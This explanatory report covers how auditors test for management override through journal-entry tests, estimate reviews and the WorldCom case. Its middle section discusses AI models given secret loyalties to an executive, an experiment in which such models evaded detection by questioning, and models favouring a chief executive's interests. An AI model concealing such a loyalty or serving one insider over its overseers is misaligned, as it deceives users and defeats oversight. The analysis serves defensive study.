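# Audit tests for management override, and whether similar tests could be run on AI training records

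## What is management override, and why do auditors assume it could happen in every company?

Management override happens when executives bypass or misuse controls that otherwise appear to work. Suppose a finance director tells a bookkeeper to add ten million dollars of invented sales to the accounts on the last night of the year, then personally approves the entry. The accounts are now false, even though the entry went through the company's approval step. Auditors, the outside accountants who examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on them, treat override as a risk at every company they audit. Their rules require them to test journal entries, review accounting estimates for bias and look into large unusual deals, whether or not they suspect anybody.

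Auditors in many countries follow standards set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), including its fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), or ISA 240. The American counterpart is *AS 2401*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of listed companies. Neither standard covers AI training, but the leaders of an AI developer have power over how their company trains its models, much as managers do over a company's accounts. This raises the question of whether anyone could test training records the way auditors test accounting records.

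A company's general ledger is the master record that holds the running balance of every account, such as cash, sales or wages owed. A journal entry is a dated record that adds to or subtracts from those balances. Routine processing generates many entries automatically, but staff can also type entries in by hand. Some amounts can't be known yet, such as how much of a bank's lending its customers will fail to repay, so management makes an accounting estimate based on its own judgement.

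Internal control is the set of procedures a company uses to try to keep its financial records accurate, such as approvals, passwords, reconciliations, and a rule that the person who pays a supplier cannot also be the person who added the supplier to the system. The audit committee is a group of board directors who oversee the financial reporting and deal with the auditor. At least formally, it has authority over the executives.

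An auditor's job is to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or lie big enough to matter to the people who rely on them. The IAASB defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The PCAOB acknowledges in its standard that a properly planned and performed audit may still miss a material fraud, and that procedures that catch errors may miss something a person is deliberately hiding.

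### Why controls bind employees better than executives

Most controls work by requiring a second person's consent. A clerk who wants to post a false entry needs a manager to approve it. A chief financial officer who wants to post the same entry needs the cooperation of people whose pay and promotion the officer decides, so the same control is much weaker.

Paragraphs .08 to .10 of the PCAOB's AS 2401 describe how executives exploit this. They can manipulate the accounting records themselves, directly or indirectly. They can also order employees to commit the fraud or ask for their help, so the person named on a false entry may only have been following instructions. Managers of a subsidiary can alter its books, and the false figures then enter the accounts of the whole group.

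Collusion makes override harder to detect because auditors trust evidence more when separate pieces of it agree. If several people inside the company give the same misleading explanation for an odd result, the explanation looks corroborated. They can also show the auditor false evidence that the controls worked. Even a letter from a customer confirming that it owes the company money is unreliable if the customer is part of the scheme.

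Executives might alter shipping documents to support sales that never took place, and dishonest staff might forge signatures or electronic approvals. Audits rarely involve authenticating such documents, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in doing so. Even a genuine contract can mislead if the parties have signed a side agreement, a private letter that changes the contract's terms, and nobody has shown it to the auditor.

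So an auditor who checks whether the approval step took place will often find that it did. This helps rule out fraud by a clerk but does little to rule out fraud by the chief executive. The IAASB notes that in a small firm under one dominant owner, requiring the owner's authorisation can make up for weak controls elsewhere and reduce the risk of employee fraud, but the owner's dominance also creates favourable conditions for override.

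Questioning executives does not help much either. The IAASB advises that asking management may produce useful information about fraud by employees, but is unlikely to do so about fraud by management. It suggests that auditors also talk to operating staff, in-house lawyers and the people who process complex transactions. It accepts that auditors are more likely to miss management fraud than employee fraud.

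### What the standards assume, exactly

Auditors normally assess a risk before deciding how much work to do on it. For management override, the IAASB removes that discretion. Under paragraph 40 of ISA 240, auditors must treat override as a fraud risk affecting the financial statements as a whole, "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of how great the risk is. Paragraph 47 repeats the phrase in requiring them to carry out the prescribed procedures, and they must then decide whether others are needed. The accompanying guidance explains that the risk is present in every company, although its level varies.

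The assessment can still add tests to the standard ones, but it can't reduce them, even if the auditor considers the executives entirely trustworthy. The IAASB describes an auditor who finds an aggressive profit target in the managers' bonus scheme and concludes that they might leave expenses out of the accounts. That auditor has to design further tests for missing expenses. In another example, a company is close to breaching the financial ratios in its loan agreements, so the auditor focuses on the value of its inventory and on debts it may have left out.

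The American rule also covers every audit, but this follows from two standards read together. Paragraph .57 of AS 2401 lists the procedures that auditors should perform to address override as part of their response to fraud risks, but it does not contain the words "every audit". Under paragraph .69 of the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, the standard on identifying risks, the auditor's identification of fraud risks should include the risk of override. Because this applies to every audit, the procedures in .57 do too. AS 2110 also classes every fraud risk as a significant risk, so the auditor must look at how the company has designed its controls against that risk and whether it has put them in place.

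Auditors assume override is possible because executives' positions allow it, however honest the executives are. The PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and to keep the possibility of fraud in mind regardless of their past experience with the company.

The rule is unusual compared with the one for revenue. Both boards also have auditors presume a fraud risk in how a company records its revenue, because inflating sales is an obvious way to inflate profit, but auditors can rebut that presumption. The IAASB gives the example of a company that rents out a single property to a single tenant. The rent is stable and predictable, nobody uses it to judge the company's performance, and an independent asset manager does the accounting. An auditor there may conclude that revenue carries no fraud risk, but must document the reasons. American auditors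 must also document such a conclusion. The IAASB considers rebuttal ordinarily inappropriate when there are significant signs of a revenue fraud risk.

Neither standard lets the auditor rebut the presumption that override is a risk, probably because the evidence would be hard to trust. With revenue, the auditor can point to facts about the business, such as a single tenant, a fixed rent and an outside bookkeeper. To rebut the risk of override, the auditor would need evidence that the executives are honest or that the controls constrain them, and much of that evidence comes from the executives or people who report to them. An auditor would see a spotless set of approvals both at an honest company and at one where fraud was competently hidden.

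### Where the rule came from

The rule is about 25 years old. In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked the Public Oversight Board, which then supervised the accounting profession's self-regulation, to examine how well audits worked. The board appointed a Panel on Audit Effectiveness, as the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) recounts in a draft standard among its *Exposure Drafts, Comment Letters, and Statements of Position*. The worry at the time was "earnings management", or nudging results towards a target. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Get a Reminder on How to Be an Auditor* reported in June 2000 that the panel's draft called for a "forensic-type" phase in every audit, in which auditors would "presume the possibility of management dishonesty" and search for places where executives could commit fraud.

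*POB Report on Audit Effectiveness*, from the finance executives' professional association, Financial Executives International, supported better training and risk assessment but objected to the mandatory phase. It warned that a presumption of possible dishonesty could seriously affect relations with the auditors. The auditors would be testing these executives' own work, but the objection has some substance because auditors depend on a company's staff for nearly everything they look at. The final report of the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, delivered on 31 August 2000, still recommended some forensic-type procedures on every audit.

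The AICPA took up the panel's recommendations in Statement on Auditing Standards No. 99 (SAS 99), issued in 2002, which required procedures against override on every audit. It applied to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002. In April 2003 the newly founded PCAOB adopted a body of AICPA standards as interim rules, including SAS 99, from which AS 2401 derives. Today's text keeps the compulsory tests, but its instruction to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty is milder than the panel's language.

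Both standards are changing. The revised ISA 240 applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company whose financial year follows the calendar, the first audit under it will be for 2027. The earlier version still governs audits of earlier periods, including the 2026 accounts. Like the revised version, it treats override as a risk in all companies.

In the United States, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page lists a project to amend AS 2401, but a revision is not close. Staff will consider aligning AS 2401 with the revised ISA 240 and with SAS No. 151, the AICPA's new fraud standard, and will take account of changes in technology. They are still evaluating feedback and drawing up a project plan, and the board has not proposed any text. The AICPA's standards board, by contrast, approved its new standard on 20 August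 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

### The same position at an AI developer

To make a large AI model, a developer first collects and filters training data, an enormous body of text, computer code and other material. Engineers write the training code and the configuration files, which hold settings such as the model's size and the mix of data. Over weeks or months, computers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and periodically save a copy, called a checkpoint. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or rewarding it for answers that a grader prefers. The developer tests the result for ability and safety, and senior people decide whether to release it. This work can leave training records: code changes, configuration files, data lists, logs, checkpoints and approvals.

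Someone with authority over this process could secretly have a model trained to serve them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raised this danger in 2025 in their work on AI-enabled coups. Kwon and colleagues took it up in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They say a model has a secret loyalty when it advances the interests of a specific actor (the "principal") and operators, auditors and users do not know. They name "an executive at an AI company" as one possible principal.

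*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, identifies company leaders and governments as the greatest concern. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training infrastructure and can bypass security and monitoring requirements. They will also be among the last people at the company whose jobs AI takes over. This reasoning is similar to the PCAOB's argument about management, because in both cases the danger comes from the position rather than from anything known about the person who holds it. The comparison with accounting is this report's inference. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of work by Kwon and colleagues, treats the problem as one of computer security. It advises developers to adopt "zero-trust" rules for access to the training process, under which nobody, including executives, gets access because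 of their rank.

*AI Integrity* (2026) includes a table of actors who might corrupt a model. It describes the insider as a person motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or a grievance, whose reach is limited to "individual access and expertise". That description fits a rogue engineer well but a chief executive badly, because an executive can tell other people to do the work (AS 2401, paragraph .08).

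Software may soon do the work of those other people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about this. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges into its codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff, such as chief executives and chief scientists, still decide whether to go ahead with a model or hold it back. The paper is concerned with AI agents that go wrong by themselves, but the figures matter for override too. A finance director needs a bookkeeper to carry out an override, and the bookkeeper may refuse or tell someone. If an AI developer's leader can give the instruction to an agent instead, fewer people are in a position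 to notice it.

The evidence that this could happen is mostly about feasibility. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a principal under narrow conditions. Auditors with a realistic degree of access, who could only question the models and read the replies, failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Direct interrogation never succeeded, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. That is a strong reason to look for other evidence, and training records are an obvious candidate. However, inspecting them may not be enough, since Kwon and colleagues also warn in the agenda that data which looks innocent can pass on hidden traits. The experiment covered only narrow loyalties, and the agenda leaves open whether anyone can build a model that looks for opportunities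 to help its principal and uses its own judgement about how to do so.

The nearest case of actual conduct they cite is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found it consulting Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. That explanation may well be right, but the behaviour alone does not show whether anyone ordered it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found a similar tendency in eight leading models. In 5,757 trials, the models made investment recommendations for a fictional company and tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. A model's tendency to favour its boss is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and an instruction to do so in the training records would be much better evidence.

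Accidental goals arise in an AI system's training without anyone intending them, but a secret loyalty needs a person to put it there. This difference matters a great deal to an auditor, because a deliberate act may leave a trace in somebody's instructions, edits or approvals. It also answers an objection raised in *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, that secret loyalties are nothing new because researchers have studied AI systems with hidden goals for a decade.

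Another objection is that the threat requires several things to be true together. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists them: training must produce the loyalty its designer intended and not some cruder trait that exposes the scheme, the model must hide that loyalty from overseers, and it must be capable and widely deployed enough to do serious harm. The essay's author thinks developers have met the first condition or nearly so, expects the last to hold once AI can do AI research by itself, and is least sure about concealment.

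The same author argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than goals that arise by accident, but several steps of the argument weaken when the attacker runs the company. Defenders could carry out the attack themselves to learn what traces it leaves, but they would need computing power to match the attacker's, and at most AI developers, defenders with that much would be working for the attacker. They could watch the chat logs in which people instruct AI research agents, unless the attacker is one of the executives who can bypass the monitoring. Once they catch someone, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model, but only the board could do that if the attacker is the chief executive.

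Two of the proposed defences are stronger because outsiders could carry them out. First, models from different companies can check each other's work, since a person who has corrupted one company's models has probably not corrupted its rivals' models. However, the essay's author thinks it more likely than not that one company will get too far ahead for this to be enough. Second, testers could probe a model for loyalty to each plausible principal in turn, since the list is short, with perhaps 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 people if it includes every insider with access to training. All of this depends on developers putting the monitoring, logging and security in place, and the author is not confident that they are doing so.

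## How do auditors test journal entries?

An executive who overrides controls to falsify the accounts has to change a figure somewhere, usually with a journal entry. Auditors therefore obtain a list of the entries a company made during the year, pick out the ones that look odd and examine the evidence behind them. American auditors follow paragraphs .58 to .62 of the PCAOB's AS 2401. The international procedure is in paragraphs 48 and 49 of the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025). The steps are nearly the same, but the two standards spell out different ones.

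Every entry changes at least two accounts. When a company pays a $1,000 electricity bill, the entry takes $1,000 from cash and adds $1,000 to electricity expense. A false entry must also change at least two accounts, so someone hiding an expense has to move the amount to another account, for example by adding it to the value of the company's equipment.

### How entries reach the ledger

The auditor begins by finding out who can start an entry, whose approval it needs, and whether staff type it straight into a computer or write it on paper first. This shows what is normal at that company, including how many entries of each type to expect and how large they usually are. If the payroll system posts all wages automatically, for instance, the auditor should ask about any wage entry typed in by hand.

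The auditor also studies the controls over entries. A company might give staff preset forms that accept only certain account numbers and approvers, or have its software list every entry that falls outside set limits. Under paragraph .60 of AS 2401, the auditor should decide whether these controls are suitably designed and check that the company has put them into operation.

If the auditor tests the controls and finds that they work, the PCAOB allows less testing of the entries themselves but still requires some substantive testing (paragraph .61), which means examining the evidence behind particular entries. This is required because an executive who orders a false entry may also have approved it.

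Automating journal entries does not remove the risk of management override. The IAASB accepts that automated processes may reduce accidental errors, but an executive may still be able to change the amounts the software posts, and this may leave little or no visible trace. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), which gives the views of the US regulator's staff and is not a rule, also warns that override is not limited to manual entries.

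Both boards also require auditors to ask the people involved in financial reporting whether they know of anything inappropriate or unusual in how the company handles journal entries. A bookkeeper may remember an executive telling them to post an unusual entry, but may be too afraid to say so. Answers that report no problems are therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Obtaining a complete list

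Next the auditor obtains the population, meaning the full set of journal entries, often as a file that the company exports from its accounting software. If somebody has removed false entries from the file, the auditor can't find them by any method of selection, so the auditor needs a completeness test to check that no entries are missing.

Paragraph 49(b) of the IAASB's standard explicitly requires auditors to gather evidence on whether they have every journal entry and other adjustment from the whole period. AS 2401 has no equivalent sentence in its paragraphs on journal entries. For American auditors, the duty comes from paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence. When they use information that the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. In *Audit Focus*, PCAOB staff apply this requirement to the list of journal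 entries, including any copy that auditors load into their own software. They list failure to test completeness as a common deficiency.

Testing controls is poorly suited to a procedure aimed at executives who bypass them, so an auditor worried about override would do better to test the list itself.

One way to do so is to take an account's opening balance, add every entry in the file and see whether the result equals the closing balance in the ledger. Here is a small invented example for the money a company owes its suppliers, in thousands of dollars:

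| | File with every entry | File missing one bill | File missing a cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bills received | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Payments made | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Another bill | +10 | missing | +10 |
| Genuine bill, November | +30 | +30 | missing |
| False reversal, 31 December | −30 | −30 | missing |
| Calculated closing balance | 125 | 115 | 125 |
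| Closing balance in the ledger | 125 | 125 | 125 |

When the $10,000 bill is missing, the calculation comes out $10,000 short and the auditor knows to look for an entry. The last column shows how the test can fail. In November the company recorded a genuine bill for $30,000, and on 31 December someone reversed it to keep the cost out of the year's accounts. Whoever prepared the file then left out both entries. Because they cancel out in both the supplier account and the expense account, the test balances for each. The company actually owes $155,000, and its reported expenses are $30,000 too low.

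The auditor can also expose the missing pair by looking for gaps in the entry numbers or comparing gross totals. In this example, the additions come to 80 in the ledger but only 50 in the file. But the company's software supplies both the entry numbers and the totals, so a person with enough control over it could falsify those too. The IAASB suggests that before choosing entries, auditors may need to consider whether the population has kept its integrity through every stage of processing. It also mentions extracting data directly from the company's systems as a response to the risk that someone has manipulated the data.

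Even a complete ledger may not explain the published accounts, because companies make further adjustments while preparing them. For example, when a group of companies combines its subsidiaries' books, it must remove any sale from one subsidiary to another, because the group has sold nothing to an outsider. Staff may also reclassify amounts, moving them from one line of the accounts to another, or type changes straight into a draft. The PCAOB warns that such adjustments generally do not appear in formal journal entries and may bypass the company's controls.

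Suppose the subsidiaries' ledgers show total expenses of $500 million and the group reports $470 million. Even if the completeness test balances in every ledger, the auditor still has $30 million to explain. If sales between subsidiaries account for $20 million of the difference, somebody removed the other $10 million while preparing the group accounts from the ledgers. The auditor has to ask for a list of these adjustments, check that they explain the full $30 million, and include them in the population of entries.

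### Choosing which entries to examine

A large company may make a million entries in a year, far too many for anyone to examine the paperwork behind each one. An auditor could pick some at random, but false entries are usually rare. Suppose 50 of the million are false and the auditor examines 60. The chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

where N is the number of entries in the pool, k is the number of false ones and n is the number the auditor examines. The fraction k/N is the chance that any single pick is false, so (1 − k/N)^n is the chance that all n picks are genuine. With these numbers, the auditor has about a 0.3% chance of finding anything.

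Suppose the auditor first filters the million entries for features that false entries tend to have, which leaves 2,000 entries, including 40 of the 50 false ones. A random sample of 60 of these has about a 70% chance of including at least one false entry. The auditor would have to examine about 24,000 entries picked at random from the full million to have the same chance.

| Entries in the pool | False entries in the pool | Entries examined | Chance of picking at least one false entry |
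|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 60 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 24,000 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 60 | 70% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 149 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 60 | 11% |

The last row shows how much the chance depends on the filter. If the filter catches only four of the false entries, the chance drops to 11%, and if it catches none, the auditor will find none even by examining the whole pool. The auditor must also recognise the false entries. If auditors recognise only half of those they examine, the 70% falls to about 45%.

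The features an auditor filters by are the selection criteria. In paragraph .61 of AS 2401, the PCAOB lists characteristics that inappropriate entries often have:

- They affect unrelated, unusual or seldom-used accounts.
- The person who made them does not normally make entries.
- Someone recorded them at the end of the period, or after the books had closed, with little or no explanation.
- Someone made them before or while preparing the accounts, and they have no account numbers.
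- They contain round numbers, or numbers that consistently end the same way.

American auditors should consider these signs when choosing which entries to test. The IAASB lists the same five as guidance in an appendix. None of them proves fraud, since an honest accountant may well post a large, round tax estimate in the first week of January.

Auditors also look at which accounts an entry affects. The PCAOB says false entries may appear in accounts with complex transactions, significant estimates, past errors or dealings between companies in the same group, and in accounts that staff have not reconciled on time. It adds that they may appear in other accounts too. Entries outside the normal course of business, such as those recording a merger, may deserve extra attention because they might not go through the same controls as entries for monthly sales.

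The IAASB's appendix suggests looking for entries by employees who have left or changed jobs, entries by people with administrator access to the software, and year-end entries that reverse themselves automatically. It also suggests using data on recent frauds to update the criteria. The standard requires auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable, because people who know what auditors usually do can hide a fraud more easily.

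PCAOB staff expect an auditor to have an appropriate reason for leaving out any entry that met the auditor's fraud criteria. An auditor who flags 2,000 entries but examines only 60 therefore has to justify leaving out the other 1,940, or else tighten the criteria until the list is short enough to examine in full.

### Examining the support and choosing the months

For each selected entry, the auditor asks for the documents behind it, such as a contract, an invoice, a delivery record or the calculation that produced the amount. The IAASB says the purpose is to find the business reason for the entry and check whether the entry reflects what happened and follows the accounting rules. An explanation from the finance department is not enough, and PCAOB staff say that auditors should also examine supporting evidence and decide whether it supports or contradicts the entry.

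Documents from outside the company are usually better evidence, but auditors often receive them through the company, and somebody could change a bank statement along the way. The PCAOB (2025) has added a paragraph to AS 1105 about external information that a company supplies in electronic form. Among other steps, auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The change applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

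Finally, auditors decide which part of the year to test. Fraudulent entries often appear at the end of a period, when executives know how far the results have fallen short of a target. Paragraph 49(c) of ISA 240 requires auditors to select entries and other adjustments from the end of the period, while the PCAOB says in paragraph .62 that testing should "ordinarily" focus there. For the rest of the year, auditors following the international standard determine whether testing is needed, and those following the American one consider it. A fraud that builds up over many months would be a reason to test the whole year, as would outliers that software finds in earlier entries.

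### WorldCom's entries

The American telephone company WorldCom falsified its accounts between 1999 and 2002 with entries that this kind of testing is meant to find. Its largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. The board asked three new directors to investigate, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) describes how executives kept reported line costs at about 42% of revenue when the true figure was typically above 50%.

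In 1999 and 2000 WorldCom executives cut reported line costs by about $3.3 billion by improperly drawing down reserves set aside for expected bills. They had nearly used up these reserves by the end of 2000, and from the first quarter of 2001 they capitalised line costs instead, which means that they recorded the spending as an asset. A company may do this with a new cable and spread its cost over the years it will be useful. WorldCom did it with ongoing running costs, which accounting rules required it to count as expenses immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* explains that the change increased both profit and assets, and would have reduced profit in later years as the company wrote the assets down.

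| Quarter | Line costs moved into assets | When staff posted the entries |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2001 | $544 million | 20–24 April 2001 |
| Second quarter of 2001 | $560 million | 17 July 2001 |
| Third quarter of 2001 | $743 million | 19 October 2001 |
| Fourth quarter of 2001 | $841 million | 23–25 January 2002 |
| First quarter of 2002 | $818 million | 12 and 17 April 2002 |

The total was about $3.5 billion. Beresford and colleagues calculated that without it, WorldCom would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the five quarters. In the first quarter of 2002, it reported a profit of $240 million when it should have shown a loss of $578 million.

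The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, directed the scheme, and the controller, David Myers, passed instructions to the accounting staff. For the first quarter, a manager received a single page with the amounts and account numbers and no other support. She had no concerns at the time, because she often posted entries of between $500 million and $1 billion without detailed support. Two quarters later, Myers told the head of capital reporting on a sticky note to assume $742 million. The investigators could not interview Sullivan or Myers, and found no direct evidence of whether the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, knew. After the scheme was discovered, Sullivan said that Ebbers had known.

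These entries showed several of the PCAOB's warning signs. Staff posted them after the quarter had ended, many were in round amounts, and the main explanation was the phrase "prepaid capacity". Some of the money went into accounts for furniture and fixtures, with no apparent connection to network capacity. Searching for unusual authors would have helped less, because the general accounting staff routinely posted huge entries. It might have caught a related transfer in August 2001. The head of property accounting, who rarely posted entries himself, split the first $544 million into ten new assets of exactly $54.4 million each. The external auditors were about to test the account that had held the money, and the investigators concluded that the timing suggested an attempt to hide it from them.

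The choice of months would have mattered too. An auditor of the 2001 accounts who tested only year-end entries could have found the $841 million from the fourth quarter, but not the $1.85 billion from the first three quarters, which also inflated that year's profit.

WorldCom's internal auditors, employees who review the company's own operations, uncovered the scheme. Led by Cynthia Cooper, they began reviewing capital spending in May 2002. On 29 May the head of capital reporting told them that "prepaid capacity" entries, at roughly $800 million a quarter, explained some of the differences between his reports. Sullivan asked them to delay the review, but they continued. After Gene Morse, one of the auditors, got access to the journal entry system, he quickly found an entry because its amount was so large and round.

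On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked for documents supporting the entries. An accountant who had posted one of the entries did not know what it was for and referred them to her superiors. Myers then admitted that he had no supporting documents and said he would not create any. On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had improperly moved $3.852 billion out of line costs. Beresford and colleagues attribute about $3.5 billion of the reduction in line costs over those five quarters to the capitalisation entries.

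Many employees knew or suspected that something was wrong. Some refused to post the entries or adjust their reports, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had raised accounting concerns with internal audit before April 2002. Staff in property accounting understood that internal audit reported to Sullivan.

The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, missed all of this. Its audits of the 2001 accounts and earlier years came before SAS 99 made tests for management override compulsory. Andersen relied mainly on assessing risks and checking controls, and did limited testing of the records themselves. The chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission had criticised this approach in October 1999, telling a panel on audit effectiveness that auditors were drawing much of their assurance from internal controls when the managers responsible for those controls were committing the fraud.

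Andersen's tests of capital spending show why the population that auditors sample from matters. Its auditors checked samples of construction projects and the forms authorising them. The false assets came from entries in the ledger and had no authorisation forms, so a sample of authorised projects could not include them. In June 2001, Andersen's staff listed improper capitalisation as a significant risk, but they judged it unlikely and thought their existing procedures were adequate.

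Andersen also had two conflicting figures for the amount moved out of unfinished construction projects in the first nine months of 2001. Its own papers showed $2.7 billion, while a schedule from WorldCom showed $5.6 billion. The investigators found no sign that Andersen had tried to explain the difference. They thought it very possible that the false entries accounted for some of it, but could not be certain.

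Each quarter Andersen asked management for a list of significant entries made after the books had closed, but its papers contain no such list. In December 2001 someone on the team wrote a note that included the words "Manual Journal Entries How deep are we going?" The papers show no further testing of manual entries. The investigators saw only some of Andersen's documents, and its staff refused to speak to them, so there may be explanations they did not hear.

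WorldCom also gave Andersen altered reports. In one, for the third quarter of 2001, staff moved $211 million of revenue from a schedule of corporate adjustments into the figures for the sales regions. The total stayed the same, so checking it would not have revealed the change. Comparing the report with the general ledger could have, because staff had not changed the ledger to match.

WorldCom repeatedly refused Andersen's requests for access to the computerised ledger. An operations manager who gained access in May 2002 found the false entries within about ten minutes. Beresford and colleagues found that Andersen had apparently never told the board's audit committee about the refusals. The IAASB now lists unwillingness to give auditors access to key electronic files as a possible sign of fraud.

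## How do auditors review estimates and unusual transactions?

WorldCom's executives needed staff to post unsupported entries. An executive can also distort the accounts with properly supported entries, by slanting an estimate or by arranging a real deal mainly to change the figures. The other two compulsory procedures, reviewing estimates for bias and looking into large unusual deals, target these methods.

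### Why estimates suit override

Suppose a finance director has to estimate how much of what customers owe will never be paid. The evidence supports any figure from $8 million to $12 million, with $10 million the best estimate. If the director records $8 million, the company's profit is $2 million higher than if they had recorded $10 million. The customer list is genuine, the arithmetic is correct and the usual people have approved the result. Only the assumption about how many customers will default is slanted, and the director can defend it as optimism.

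Under paragraph .13 of the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the American standard on evaluating audit results, an estimate within the reasonable range is not ordinarily a misstatement, so the auditor can't simply tell the company to correct the figure. If the director had recorded $7 million, the auditor would count a misstatement of $1 million, the difference from the nearest reasonable figure.

Suppose the company makes five estimates like this and adjusts each one to add $2 million to profit. Profit rises by $10 million, although each estimate is reasonable by itself. Under paragraph .27, auditors should consider whether estimates that are individually reasonable, but all move profit in the same direction, indicate bias. If they find bias, they should add its effect to any errors the company has left uncorrected and decide whether the accounts are materially wrong. Managers can show a similar bias by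 accepting an auditor's corrections that raise profit but rejecting those that lower it.

Executives sometimes want to understate profit. The IAASB describes how they can smooth earnings by overstating provisions (the amounts a company sets aside for expected costs) in a good year and understating them in a bad one. So the PCAOB also asks auditors to look for estimates that cluster at one end of the reasonable range one year and at the other end the next.

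The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted in 2019 that estimates were becoming more common and more significant as accounting rules changed, and that they were often among the riskiest areas of an audit.

### Comparing old estimates with what happened

In the retrospective review described in paragraph .64 of the PCAOB's AS 2401, the auditor compares the prior year's estimates with the actual results, if there are any yet, and considers whether the differences suggest bias. This can help when the auditor cannot prove that this year's estimate is slanted, because managers who slanted estimates in one direction last year may be doing the same now.

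Neither board intends the review as a judgment of the earlier audit. A company might reasonably expect to lose $10 million on unpaid bills, then lose $14 million because its largest customer's factory burns down in March. Nobody could have known that in December, so the auditor who accepted the estimate made no mistake. To judge whether managers were biased, the auditor has to work out what they knew when they made the estimate, which is much harder than comparing the estimate with the actual loss.

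AS 2401 limits the review to estimates for which the auditor has already assessed a fraud risk. This saves work, but an auditor who wrongly considers an estimate harmless doesn't have to look back at it. Paragraph 28 of the IAASB's ISA 240 (Revised) has no such limit. It makes the review one of the procedures for identifying fraud risks, and auditors decide how extensive it should be based on the nature of the estimates.

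The international rule also covers estimates whose outcome is still unknown. If a company has estimated the cost of cleaning up a mine in 2040, the auditor can compare that figure with the company's later estimate. This is weaker evidence than an actual bill, because management produces both numbers.

If the auditor finds signs of bias, the auditor then decides whether they point to fraud. Under paragraph .65 of AS 2401, the auditor considers the circumstances behind the bias. The PCAOB gives the example of information suggesting that management might order adjustments to the current estimates to reach an earnings target. Under paragraphs 50 and 51 of ISA 240, the auditor takes the retrospective review into account and re-evaluates the estimates as a whole. The IAASB's other signs of bias include a change of method that no new information justifies and an unsuitable adjustment to a model's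 output. If the bias may be intentional, the auditor may bring in forensic specialists to interview staff and read internal messages.

Auditors also test the current estimate directly. PCAOB staff describe approaches that include producing an independent estimate to compare with the company's, and checking what happened after the year end, such as whether a doubtful customer paid in January.

### A worked example

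An invented company sells machines with a one-year warranty. At the end of each year, it estimates what it will spend the next year repairing the machines it has just sold. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year of sale | Estimated repair cost | Actual repair cost | Shortfall in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| 2019 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
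| 2020 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 2022 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| 2024 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose the auditor considers anything below $1 million too small to matter. Every shortfall is well under that, and no estimate is more than 4% below the actual cost. An auditor who looked back only one year, the minimum AS 2401 requires, would see a shortfall of $0.3 million and probably not investigate further.

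Over eight years, however, every error is in the direction that favours profit. If an honest estimate is equally likely to turn out too high or too low, and each year's error is independent of the others, the chance that all eight are too low is

(1/2)^8 = 1/256

or about 0.4%. The size of the errors makes no difference to this calculation, which is why it can expose a slant that is too small to notice in any one year. Neither AS 2401 nor ISA 240 prescribes such a calculation, but it shows why an auditor might look back further than the minimum.

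An audit firm with 256 honest clients, each with eight such estimates, would expect about one client to show this pattern by luck. The result therefore doesn't mean there is only a 1 in 256 chance that the managers are honest.

Each shortfall raises profit in the year of sale and lowers it the next year, when the unexpected repair bills arrive. In 2018, for example, the new estimate was $0.2 million too low, but the company also paid $0.3 million for repairs that it should have counted in 2017, so its 2018 profit was $0.1 million too low. The shortfalls add up to $2.7 million, but total profit over the eight years was overstated by only $0.3 million, the size of the last shortfall. To inflate profit every year this way, executives would have to make the shortfall bigger every year. These shortfalls don't keep growing, which makes an innocent explanation more plausible.

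A company's estimates might fall short every year without any intent to mislead, for example because the price of spare parts kept rising and the company based each estimate on the previous year's prices. The auditor could check whether competitors' estimates also fell short, and could recalculate each estimate from what the company knew at the time. Even so, an honest company would probably have changed its method after its estimates had been too low for several years.

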